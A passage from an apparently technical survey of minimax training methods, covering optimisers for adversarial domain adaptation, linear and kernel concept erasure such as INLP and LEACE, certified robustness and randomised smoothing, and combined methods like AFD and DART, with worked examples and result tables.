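| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 | 0.116 |
| RK2 | 2 | 1.001 | 0.104 |

RK2 removes the outward drift that finite steps add. This is enough for convergence when the game's curvature pulls the players inwards, but not on uv, where even infinitely small steps would circle forever.

The ranking was different on real networks. Acuna and colleagues trained DANN to transfer from MNIST to USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, and tuned each optimiser's settings.

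| Optimiser | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Extragradient | 86.7 |
| Gradient descent | 90.0 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 93.2 |
| Consensus optimisation | 93.8 |
| RK2 | 95.3 |
| RK4, with four gradients per step | 95.9 |

They state that popular game optimisers do not outperform gradient descent in practice. Their figures support this for extragradient but not for consensus optimisation, which narrowly beat gradient descent with momentum. Extragradient training diverged at learning rates above 0.006. One possible reason, based on their analysis, is that extragradient has its own step-size limit where curvature outweighs rotation. With curvature a and no rotation, extragradient steps must stay below 1/a, whereas plain descent and RK2 converge up to 2/a. The comparison used one random seed, and they chose each optimiser's settings using target labels.

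RK2 also raised DANN's accuracy on VisDA, from 71.7 to 73.8 per cent. With a newer adversarial method, RK2 reached 76.4 per cent in 10,500 iterations, while gradient descent with momentum reached 72.9 per cent in 29,500. In a separate timing test, an RK2 iteration took 0.49 seconds and a momentum iteration 0.26. At those speeds, the RK2 run would take about 86 minutes and the momentum run 128, so RK2 would save about a third of the time with about two thirds fewer iterations. On the 12 transfers between Amazon reviews, RK2 raised DANN's average from 76.3 to 78.1 per cent, but the 76.3 figure came from an earlier paper and the RK2 runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

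### Gradient penalties

Consensus optimisation adds a penalty on the size of the players' gradients, which both players try to reduce:

w′ = w − ηG(w) − γ∇(½‖G(w)‖²)

For f = uv, ½‖G‖² is ½(u² + v²), so the extra term pulls straight towards the solution, and setting γ = η² gives exactly the extragradient step. On other games the extra term can pull in the wrong direction, because it attracts the players to any point where both gradients vanish. If f = −½u² − ½v², the outer player should move away from u = 0, its worst choice, but a γ larger than η pulls it towards 0.

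The method is sensitive to γ. Acuna and colleagues got their 93.8 per cent with γ = 0.0001. When they excluded that value, their best result was 91.6 per cent, lower than that of gradient descent with momentum.

A different gradient penalty limits how steeply the inner player's output changes with its input. It addresses vanishing gradients from an overconfident discriminator, not circling. Suppose a Wasserstein critic assigns the score kz to a feature z, with source features at z = 1 and target features at z = −1. Its objective is the difference between the two scores, 2k, which grows without limit as k increases. Subtracting a penalty of 10(k − 1)² puts the maximum at k = 1.1, which keeps the encoder's gradient moderate. Because this penalty changes the inner player's objective, it may also change the solution.

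### Tracking several candidate replies

The K-beam method of Hamm and Noh addresses best responses that jump. It keeps K candidate replies at once. In each round, the program

1. computes f at the current u for every candidate v;
2. moves u one step down the gradient at the candidate with the highest f;
3. moves every candidate one step up its own gradient at the new u.

With K = 1 this is alternating gradient descent-ascent. Suppose the game is v² − u² + 2uv, the two candidates for v are 0.5 and −0.5, and the step size is 0.1. Starting from u = 0, a step against the candidate 0.5 moves u to −0.1. At that point, f is 0.14 for that candidate and 0.34 for the other, so the next step uses −0.5 and moves u to −0.02. After that, u stays within 0.1 of zero, and smaller steps bring it closer.

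Hamm and Noh found that alternating steps failed on four of the six surfaces: the three without a saddle point and one whose saddle point is unstable. K-beam solved all four with enough candidates. A surface like the one above needs at least two candidates, but both may climb to the same end of the range, so using more was more reliable.

They then trained generative adversarial networks to imitate points from a mixture of seven tight clusters. Over ten runs for each K, using more candidates brought the generated points closer to the true mixture in fewer iterations and made the results more consistent across runs. The time per iteration grew more slowly than the number of candidates, because a graphics processor can update them in parallel. Compared with one candidate, each iteration took 1.07 times as long with two, 1.63 times with five and 2.26 times with ten.

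Adapting MNIST to MNIST-M gave the clearest result. Some of the ten runs failed with one or two candidates, but all of them converged with five or ten, with a source error of about 2 per cent and a target error of about 27 per cent. That target error was no lower than in the successful runs with one candidate, so K-beam made training more reliable without improving the best outcome. A designer could also run ordinary training several times and discard the failures, which are visible from the source labels alone, but even two runs would take more computation than one run with five candidates.

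Hamm and Noh's convergence theorem assumes that f is convex in u, that every best response has a candidate near it, and that every candidate is near a local maximum. Nobody can check how many candidates a deep discriminator would need. Counting parameter settings would overestimate the number, because discriminators that differ only in the order of their hidden units give the encoder the same gradient.

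K-beam did less well in censoring. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, trained a video filter to keep people's actions recognisable while hiding attributes such as identity. They compared gradient reversal, a version of K-beam with up to eight adversaries, and maximum-entropy training. To test each filter, they froze it, trained ten new networks of different designs to recover the hidden attribute, and reported the highest accuracy. They found that maximum-entropy training gave the best balance of privacy and task accuracy, and that K-beam needed heavy tuning.

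The entropy method changes the encoder's objective, so its success does not come from solving the original game better. But Wu and colleagues improved it further by training several adversaries and updating the filter against only the most confident one, an idea close to K-beam. They also periodically replaced the adversaries with newly initialised networks, which they trained on the frozen filter before resuming. These restarts stop the filter from specialising against one set of adversaries.

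### Smoothing only the task loss

Two settings of a network's weights can have the same loss, but the loss may rise faster around one than the other. If the loss has curvature 1 around one minimum and 100 around another, a move of 0.1 raises it by 0.005 around the first and 0.5 around the second. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, found that domain-adversarial training was more stable and more accurate on the target domain when the task loss was flat around the solution. They hypothesise that a flatter task loss also makes the adversarial loss smoother for the encoder, so larger steps still reduce the divergence.

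To find flatter solutions, they use sharpness-aware minimisation. It replaces the task loss T with its worst value after any small change Δ to the weights:

min over e and h of max over Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of T((e, h) + Δ)

At each step, the program moves the weights a distance r up the gradient of T, computes the gradient of T there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This resembles a one-step attack on the weights instead of the pixels. The adversarial part of the objective is unchanged.

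Accuracy depends heavily on which loss is smoothed, as the table shows for CDAN on the transfer from Art to Clipart in Office-Home.

| Smoothed loss | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.3 |
| Task loss | 55.7 |
| Adversarial loss | 51.0 |
| Both | 54.9 |

A smoothed discriminator told the domains apart less accurately, so it gave the encoder a worse signal.

Smoothing the task loss raised CDAN's average over the 12 Office-Home transfers from 68.4 to 69.5 per cent with a ResNet-50 and from 79.3 to 82.4 per cent with a transformer. It added 1.8 points on DomainNet, a dataset with 345 categories, and between 0.8 and 1.5 points to DANN on four transfers with a ResNet-50. Each step needs an extra gradient computation. Rangwani and colleagues have no automatic way to choose r and used values from 0.005 to 0.05, depending on the dataset.

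### Reusing gradients in robust training

The main difficulty in robust training is the cost of the inner search, which needs a gradient computation for every step of PGD.

A single backward pass through a network can compute the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input. PGD training discards the weight gradients during the attack. In 2019, Ali Shafahi and others proposed using both. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row, updating the classifier and the perturbations from the same backward pass each time. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

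With m = 8, a perturbation gets eight updates, but the classifier also changes eight times, so the attack is always slightly out of date, as a discriminator is. The method saves computation by skipping the fresh search that otherwise protects robust training from this lag. More repeats strengthen the attack but also make the classifier take more consecutive steps on the same images.

### Step sizes that adapt during training

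The right ratio between the players' speeds depends on constants that nobody knows for a real network. *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), sets the two step sizes from the gradients seen so far. Let mᵤ and mᵥ be the square roots of the accumulated squared gradient lengths of the outer and inner players. Apart from caps and a small minimum, the step sizes are proportional to

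outer: ‖∇ᵤf‖ / max(mᵤ, mᵥ)

inner: ‖∇ᵥf‖ / mᵥ

If mᵤ is 2 and mᵥ is 10, the outer step is a fifth of what it would be with mᵤ alone. The outer player therefore takes smaller steps when the inner player's gradients have been large. Large inner gradients suggest that v has been far from its best response.

The method, AdaSGDA, also changes the direction of each step by treating a layer's averaged gradient as a matrix and giving all its principal directions equal weight. For example, a diagonal gradient with entries 10 and 0.1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1, so a single steep direction cannot dominate the step. The existing optimiser Muon uses the same technique. A second version, AdaSGDA-VR, also reduces noise by comparing gradients on the same batch at the current and previous parameters.

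Zhai and colleagues prove that the average gradient of the value function shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) after T steps, or T^(−1/3) with noise reduction. Making the gradient ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps, or 1,000 times as many with noise reduction. Because the batches must also grow with T, the number of examples rises by a factor of 100,000, or 10,000 with noise reduction. The proofs require f to be strongly concave in v, which rules out ordinary deep discriminators. They call the method parameter-free because it can be run without knowing the game's smoothness or curvature, but its theoretical settings still depend on T.

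They tested it on Sinha and colleagues' penalised robust game and on generative adversarial networks with a penalty on the critic's slope. The table gives results after 70 minutes of training. The first column shows the difference between generated and real CIFAR-10 images, and the second shows the training loss of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters under perturbed embeddings. Lower is better in both.

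| Optimiser | Image difference | Language model loss |
|---|---|---|
| D-AdaST, an earlier adaptive method | 134.7 | – |
| Muon | 79.2 | 6.13 |
| AdaSGDA | 75.9 | 6.02 |
| AdaSGDA-VR | 66.9 | 5.88 |

On the images, Muon alone gave most of the improvement over D-AdaST, and the new step-size rule added only a little. The comparisons for the robust game use loss and ordinary accuracy, so they show that training is faster but not that the networks resist attacks better.

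Ha shows how much can be gained over simpler methods. With noisy gradients, the number of steps must grow as C⁴ for stochastic gradient descent-ascent with a fixed ratio of speeds and non-increasing step sizes. A smoothed variant from 2022, which pulls u toward a slowly moving average of its past values, reduces this growth to about C².

Making the inner player much faster does not close this gap. In Ha's construction, if the inner player is R times as fast, one noisy inner step causes an error in u that takes about R/C² times as long to remove as to create. The theorem does not cover step sizes that rise and fall or become negative, or ratios that change during training, as AdaSGDA's does.

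### Which gains carry over between tasks

Domain adaptation and censoring use the same updates with different labels, so an optimiser that prevents circling in one should usually do so in the other. It is less certain that this improves the final result. Acuna et al. and Rangwani et al. measured target accuracy, not how much a new attacker could recover from a censored representation. Smoothing the adversary looks especially risky in censoring, because an adversary that underestimates how much private information remains in z hides a leak.

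Robust training has less to gain from extragradient, optimistic or Runge–Kutta steps, because PGD starts a new search for each batch, which leaves little lag to correct. These methods might help more when training carries perturbations over from one step to the next, as in the gradient-reuse method.

K-beam's low computational overhead does not carry over to robust training either. When the candidates are discriminators, they share one pass through the encoder and are often much smaller than it. In robust training, each candidate attack needs its own passes through the whole classifier, so ten candidates take nearly ten times as much computation as one. The benefit would probably be small, because Mądry and colleagues found that PGD searches from different starts reached similar losses. Near-ties between attacks can still mislead the outer player, but K-beam as Hamm and Noh tested it descends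 on only one candidate at a time, unlike the method of Latorre and colleagues.

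## Replacing the trained adversary with a formula

A linear classifier can be trained robustly without running an attack, because the worst change within the budget ε lowers the margin by exactly ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|. Substituting this formula for the inner maximisation leaves an ordinary minimisation. Similar shortcuts elsewhere in the three tasks either solve the inner problem exactly for a narrow class of adversaries or bound its value for every adversary.

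### Repeated projection and its minimax version

Suppose an encoder has finished training, and its owner wants to hide s from anyone who applies a linear classifier to its features z. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which

1. trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict s from z;
2. removes from every z its component along w, leaving z − (w·z / w·w) w;
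3. repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier beats the majority guess.

Each classifier is still a trained adversary, but the features stay fixed while it trains. After 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent.

INLP can remove more than necessary, because the direction that the best classifier uses is not always the one whose removal weakens every classifier most. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) instead choose the directions through a game. A linear classifier is trained to minimise its loss, while a projection that removes a fixed number of directions is trained to maximise that loss. Their method, R-LACE, allows directions to be partially removed during training. They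 describe this relaxed game as convex-concave, but the log loss is convex in the projection as well as in the classifier. The usual theorems require it to be concave in the projection, so they don't guarantee a saddle point, although the method worked well in the paper's tests.

One test used features that the language model BERT computes from short biographies. The task was to predict each person's profession while hiding their gender. Accuracies are in per cent, and always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5.

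| Method | Directions removed | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |

They also trained BERT itself on the task with gradient reversal. The adversary's accuracy fell to near chance during training, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99 per cent accuracy. Applying R-LACE to a BERT trained without an adversary reduced gender accuracy to 54.6 per cent. Both versions predicted professions with about 85 per cent accuracy.

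### The equal-means condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear erasure does not require an adversary. If every group has the same mean feature vector, and only then, no linear classifier can predict s with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as log loss.

To see why equal means are enough, let the classifier's score be w·z + b. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If every group has mean m, every group's average score is w·m + b, so the classifier does no better than one that gives every input that score.

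Equal means are also necessary. Suppose a share p of people belong to group 1, and the groups have means m₀ and m₁. At the best constant guess, the slope of the log loss in w is

−p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

If the means differ, moving w a little in the direction of m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss.

Any linear map that sends the difference d = m₁ − m₀ to zero therefore protects s against these classifiers. The simplest such map removes each point's component along d. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that this single projection protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

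LEACE is the map that meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the features. For two groups it is

r(z) = z − [a·(z − m) / (a·d)] d, with a = C⁻¹d

where m is the overall mean of z and C is its covariance matrix. Up to scale, a·(z − m) is the best linear estimate of s, so LEACE moves each point along d in proportion to how strongly its features predict s. Equivalently, one can rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, remove the component along the difference in means, and undo the rescaling.

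Belrose and colleagues give an example with two features. Let z₁ and s each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let z₂ = z₁ + s. The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d = (0, 2). The features have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, which gives a = (−2, 2) and r(z) = (z₁, z₁).

| z | s | Component along d removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
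| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both maps hide s completely here. The simple projection changes the features by 2 in mean square and LEACE by only 1, because LEACE keeps the part of z₂ that z₁ can predict.

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance in about a hundredth of the time R-LACE took. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

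### Attackers outside the linear guarantee

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and z is a single number that is always 0 for women and is −1 or 1, equally often, for men. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression gives everyone a probability of one half. But an attacker who squares z identifies everybody's sex. Even the linear rule "man if z is above 1/2" is right 75 per cent of the time, which the theorem allows because it limits convex losses, not accuracy.

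Real features leak in the same way. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 85.0 per cent accuracy after INLP, and with more than 90 per cent after R-LACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using features from four pretrained networks. On the data used to compute the formula, a linear attacker had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but the theorem guarantees this, so the result is not evidence of privacy. On new people, whose group means differ slightly from the estimates, linear attackers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90.

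Erasure also harms the task when s is associated with the task label. He and colleagues wanted to share features of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapse, compared with 11 per cent of those without. If the tube and no-tube groups had equal feature means within each diagnosis, their overall means would lie 88 and 11 per cent of the way from the healthy mean to the collapsed mean. These overall means can be equal only if the healthy and collapsed means are also equal, which would leave a linear classifier unable to distinguish the two diagnoses. Useful features with equal overall means for the two groups must therefore have different means for them within at least one diagnosis.

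The LEACE variant from He and colleagues equalises the means within each diagnosis instead. The table gives AUCs. The attacker in the last column is given the diagnosis.

| Features | Diagnosis, linear | Diagnosis, neural network | Tube, within a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| Variant | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

The variant recovers most of what linear users lost, but by design it allows an observer to infer the tube from the diagnosis. Like the original version, it does not stop a nonlinear attacker. Choosing between the two is similar to choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds.

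### Matching means, covariances and kernels

In the example with men at −1 and 1, adding z² as a second feature would reveal the groups, because its mean is 1 for men and 0 for women. Moment matching uses this idea in domain adaptation. The encoder minimises the task loss plus λ times a distance between the source and target features, such as

‖m_S − m_T‖² for the means

‖C_S − C_T‖² for the covariance matrices, summing the squared differences of their entries

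The square root of the first distance is the largest gap in average score that a linear function with weights of length 1 can produce. The square root of the second is the corresponding gap for quadratic functions of the centred features. Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko used covariance matching to train deep networks in 2016. Neither distance measures differences that appear only in higher moments.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers a much larger class. The inner player may choose any function g from a family of smooth functions of limited size, and maximises the source average of g minus the target average. A Wasserstein critic has the same objective but a different limit on g, and needs training. For MMD, the maximum has a formula:

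MMD² = avg k(z_S, z_S′) + avg k(z_T, z_T′) − 2 avg k(z_S, z_T)

The averages run over pairs of inputs, and the kernel k measures how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2b²). With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with equal means, MMD² between men and women is 0.35 when b = 1.

The width b still needs choosing. If all source features lie at 0 and all target features at t, then with b = 1

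MMD² = 2 − 2 exp(−t²/2)

The slope is 1.21 at t = 1 but 0.00004 at t = 5, so distant domains give the encoder almost no gradient, as they do with an overconfident discriminator. A wider kernel fixes this but is less sensitive to fine differences, so programs often sum kernels of several widths. MMD is also computed from each batch alone, whereas a discriminator's weights retain what it learned from earlier batches.

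Results do not clearly favour either approach. In a 2018 comparison on Office-Home, Mingsheng Long and others reported an average of 56.3 per cent for an MMD method and 57.6 for DANN. MMD did better in two later tests. DSAN, which applies MMD class by class, beat DANN in reruns by Chaddad and colleagues, and mean matching beat it in a small test by Tran and colleagues. Both gaps on Office-Home are smaller than the change in DANN's own score when it was rerun. Using a formula does not fix problems that come from matching itself, such as different label rates or swapped classes.

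### Formulas for nonlinear censoring

The same kernels can measure how much z depends on a sensitive attribute s. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of z and functions of s. If s is binary, with a share p of the data in one group, then HSIC with the simplest kernel on s equals p²(1 − p)² times the MMD² between the two groups. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC in place of a trained adversary. According to the paper, earlier methods mapped the features through a kernel and then erased s linearly, which protects only against attackers who are linear in that kernel's space. Obliviator's encoder instead has to make its output independent of s under a kernel applied to that output.

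Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, bounded the leak itself. Since z depends on s only through the input x,

I(z; s) = I(z; x) − H(x | s) + H(x | z, s)

The encoder cannot change the middle term. The other two have upper bounds that a program can compute:

I(z; s) ≤ average KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) − H(x | s) − average log q(x | z, s)

Here r is any fixed distribution for z, and q is a decoder that reconstructs x from z and s. The encoder and decoder both minimise the bound, so training needs no adversary. The KL term penalises the encoder for keeping information in z. Since the decoder already has s, storing s in z brings no benefit.

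The bound holds against every attacker, but it can be loose. Suppose x consists of s and one other random bit, and z is a copy of the other bit, so z reveals nothing about s. With the best r and a perfect decoder, the bound is 0. If the decoder gives the right x a probability of only 90 per cent, the bound rises to 0.105 nats, although z still reveals nothing about s. An imperfect adversary, by contrast, underestimates the leakage. For real images H(x | s) is unknown, so the bound is useful for training but can't certify how little z leaks. Moyer and colleagues reported that their method matched or beat adversarial ones.

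In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also give the decoder s, but penalise HSIC instead of compressing z. They prove that if the decoder reconstructs x exactly and z is exactly independent of s, then z keeps all the information in x except s. The proof assumes that x is made from s and a remainder independent of s, and training may not achieve exact reconstruction or exact independence. On the BERT biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56 per cent, profession accuracy was about 74 per cent with their features and about 56 per cent with Obliviator's, or 61 per cent when Obliviator used profession labels.

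These measurements cover only particular attackers, and a general guarantee may be impossible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible method can hide s from every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, z could contain s in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find s without the key. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) also call the problem largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*.

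### Certified training

In robust learning, an attack finds one harmful change, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead:

loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified bound

If the bound is small, the worst case must be small too, which a low loss under an attack does not guarantee.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute an upper bound. Each pixel starts as the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weight matrix W turns an interval with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A rectified linear unit replaces negative endpoints with 0. At the output, the program takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for every other label, and computes the loss from these scores. For a linear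 classifier, this bound is exact.

With more layers the bound becomes loose, because each unit's interval is computed separately, ignoring how the units vary together. Let a pixel x vary between −1 and 1, and let two hidden units both compute x + 1. If the margin is 1 plus the first unit minus the second, it is always 1, and the worst-case logistic loss is 0.31. But each unit has the interval from 0 to 2, so the margin's interval runs from −1 to 3, and the certified loss is 1.31. Because that interval includes negative margins, the bound cannot prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

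Training on such bounds favours networks that are easy to certify, which lowers their accuracy. In 2023, Alessandro De Palma and others reported about 53 per cent clean and 35 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both figures are about 40 points below those of the most robust network on RobustBench. The true gap in robustness may be smaller, because accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower limit. At 2/255, where the intervals stay narrower, De Palma and others reached about 80 per cent clean and 63 per cent certified accuracy. *CTBench* (2025), by Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev, compared certified training methods under equal conditions and found that much of the apparent advantage of newer methods disappeared once older ones were tuned as carefully.

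### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual layers, so it works for networks of any size. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times, and outputs the label that the network chooses most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this label has a probability p above one half, no change to the input shorter than

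R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst possible decision boundary is flat, and moving the input a distance r straight towards it lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the total length of the change can be at most R = 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if each changes by the same amount, that amount can be at most about 1.5/255, far below the usual 8/255. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because a program has to estimate p from samples, often thousands per image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at a length of 0.5.

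In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same certificate to protect privacy. If every input within R gets the same answer, an observer who sees only the answer cannot tell those inputs apart. In their test, an attacker tried to reconstruct typical training faces by querying a classifier, and smoothing cut the success rate from 73 to 4 per cent. With a milder setting, the attacker succeeded 21 per cent of the time and the classifier kept 98.4 per cent accuracy. When training with differential privacy gave similar protection, accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent. Smoothing did not stop attackers from copying the whole classifier.

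### When to keep a trained adversary

Linear erasure is suitable when the owner of the features controls how they are used. Ravfogel and colleagues advise passing the output of INLP only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. In that setting, a closed form is faster than a trained adversary and cannot lag behind the encoder. If the features will be released to others, who can apply any model to them, the owner needs a nonlinear method (a kernel penalty or a trained adversary) and a newly trained attacker to test it.

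Upper bounds are worth computing only when they are tight enough to act on, and in Luo and colleagues' work the bounds on disparity were too loose. Certified training is most useful at small perturbation budgets, or where a user needs proof and can accept lower accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, training against PGD gives much more accurate networks, but without a proof that they are robust. Domain adaptation has no attacker to guard against, so a distance that misses some differences between domains is acceptable if target accuracy is good, and MMD is a sensible first choice when a discriminator is hard to train.

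## Systems that play two of the games at once

If an attacker alters every image in a dataset, the altered images form a second domain with its own distribution. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD; Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats robust learning as domain adaptation. It trains an encoder whose features do not reveal whether an image is clean or attacked. A task head that works on clean features should then also work on attacked ones.

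Let z and z′ be the features of a clean image and its attacked version, and let D(z, y) be the discriminator's probability that z comes from a clean image with label y.

| Player | Goal |
|---|---|
| Attacker, using PGD | Raise the task loss on attacked images |
| Encoder and task head | Lower the task loss on clean images |
| Discriminator | Lower −avg log D(z, y) − avg log(1 − D(z′, y)) |
| Encoder, in a separate step | Lower −avg log D(z′, y) |

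For each batch, the program runs the attack and then makes the other three updates in this order. The encoder's separate step uses inverted labels to avoid vanishing gradients. A second version of AFD, which uses a Wasserstein critic instead, did better in most tests.

AFD is not a single minimax problem, because the attacker raises a loss that no other player directly lowers. But it avoids two failures of ordinary domain adaptation. An attack leaves the true labels unchanged, so clean and attacked data have the same label proportions. The discriminator also receives those labels, so it can detect when the encoder matches attacked 3s to clean 8s.

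The Ben-David bound limits the error on attacked images to the sum of the clean error, the divergence between clean and attacked features, and a constant. Bashivan and colleagues argue that AFD should therefore resist unfamiliar attacks better than PGD training, which minimises only a lower bound on the worst case. However, their bound covers only the attack used to generate the attacked images. A stronger attack produces a different domain, which may diverge more from the clean one.

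They trained the same network in three ways on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.9 | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| TRADES | 81.9 | 53.3 | 43.5 |
| AFD with a Wasserstein critic | 86.0 | 59.4 | 37.3 |

AFD did best under PGD but clearly worse than TRADES under AutoAttack, and the same was true of AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

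Bashivan and colleagues also ran nine attacks, most of them not used in training, and averaged accuracy over a wide range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, AFD had the highest average on eight of the nine. Under PGD with a limit on the total length of the change, for example, AFD averaged 54 per cent and TRADES 22. The exception was AutoAttack, where AFD averaged 24 per cent and TRADES 25.

These averages may overstate AFD's robustness. Under per-pixel PGD, its average over budgets up to about 0.125 was 56 per cent, only slightly below its 59.4 per cent at 0.031. An effective attack should succeed much more often with four times the budget, so the network was probably masking its gradients. That would weaken the other gradient-based attacks too.

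### The worst case without labels

AFD needs the label of every image it attacks. In robust domain adaptation, the model must resist attacks on a target domain whose training images are unlabelled, so the loss that PGD should raise is undefined for those images.

The direction of the attack can depend on the missing label. In the earlier linear classifier example, the worst change lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.5 because the label was +1. If the label were −1, the worst change would raise the score to 1.1.

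The usual answer is a pseudo-label, which is the prediction of a network that has already adapted to the target. If the pseudo-label is wrong, PGD searches in the wrong direction and training makes a wrong prediction harder to change. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, give a simple bound for a fixed "teacher" network that supplies the pseudo-labels:

attacked target error ≤ disagreement with the teacher under attack + teacher's clean target error

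If the teacher's pseudo-labels are wrong on 20 per cent of target images, and an attack can make the model's predictions differ from those labels on 10 per cent, the model's error under attack is at most 30 per cent. Robust training reduces only the 10 per cent. A model trained on its own pseudo-labels can also reinforce its early mistakes.

### DART

Divergence Aware Adversarial Training, or DART, combines pseudo-labels with a discriminator. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, extend the Ben-David bound to attacks:

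attacked target error ≤ source error + 2 × max over attacks of (d + β) + an allowance for the limited sample

The divergence d and the smallest joint error β have the same meaning as in the original bound, but apply to the source and the attacked target images. Attacks can increase β, so DART tries to control it instead of treating it as negligible. β cannot exceed the current model's own total error on the two domains, and pseudo-labels provide an estimate of the target part. With a DANN discriminator, the objective becomes

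min over e and h of max over v and δ of T − λ₁A + λ₂P

T is the task loss on the source, A is the discriminator's loss on source and attacked target features, and P is the task loss on attacked target images with pseudo-labels. The attacker therefore looks for a change that makes the image easier to recognise as a target image and harder to classify.

A DANN network generates the pseudo-labels at first. The model being trained takes over the labelling whenever it does better on a small labelled set of target images.

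Wang and colleagues tested 46 pairs of domains with a budget of 2/255. Each cell in the table gives average target accuracy, in per cent, on clean images and under AutoAttack. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven categories. ARTUDA is an earlier method that combines DANN and TRADES.

| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
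| PGD training on the source | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
| TRADES with pseudo-labels | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
| DART | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |

Adaptation alone gave almost no robustness on the three object datasets, and robustness learned on the source carried over poorly to the target. Pseudo-labels account for most of the improvement. TRADES with pseudo-labels has no discriminator during robust training, yet it beat ARTUDA on every dataset except the digits. It also narrowly beat this version of DART on Office-Home, although a version of DART that also attacks the source images reached 41.6 per cent there.

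Part of DART's lead comes from updating its pseudo-labels. When Wang and colleagues gave TRADES the same updating scheme on three transfers, DART led it under attack by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. They tuned every method on labelled target images, so a user without such labels should expect lower accuracy.

### Two inner players and one encoder

In DART, the discriminator and the attacker maximise the same function, so they count mathematically as one inner player that chooses both v and δ. Danskin's theorem then requires the best pair, which is harder to find than a best reply by each player to the other. Suppose both numbers lie between −1 and 1 and the inner players maximise

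δv + 0.2δ

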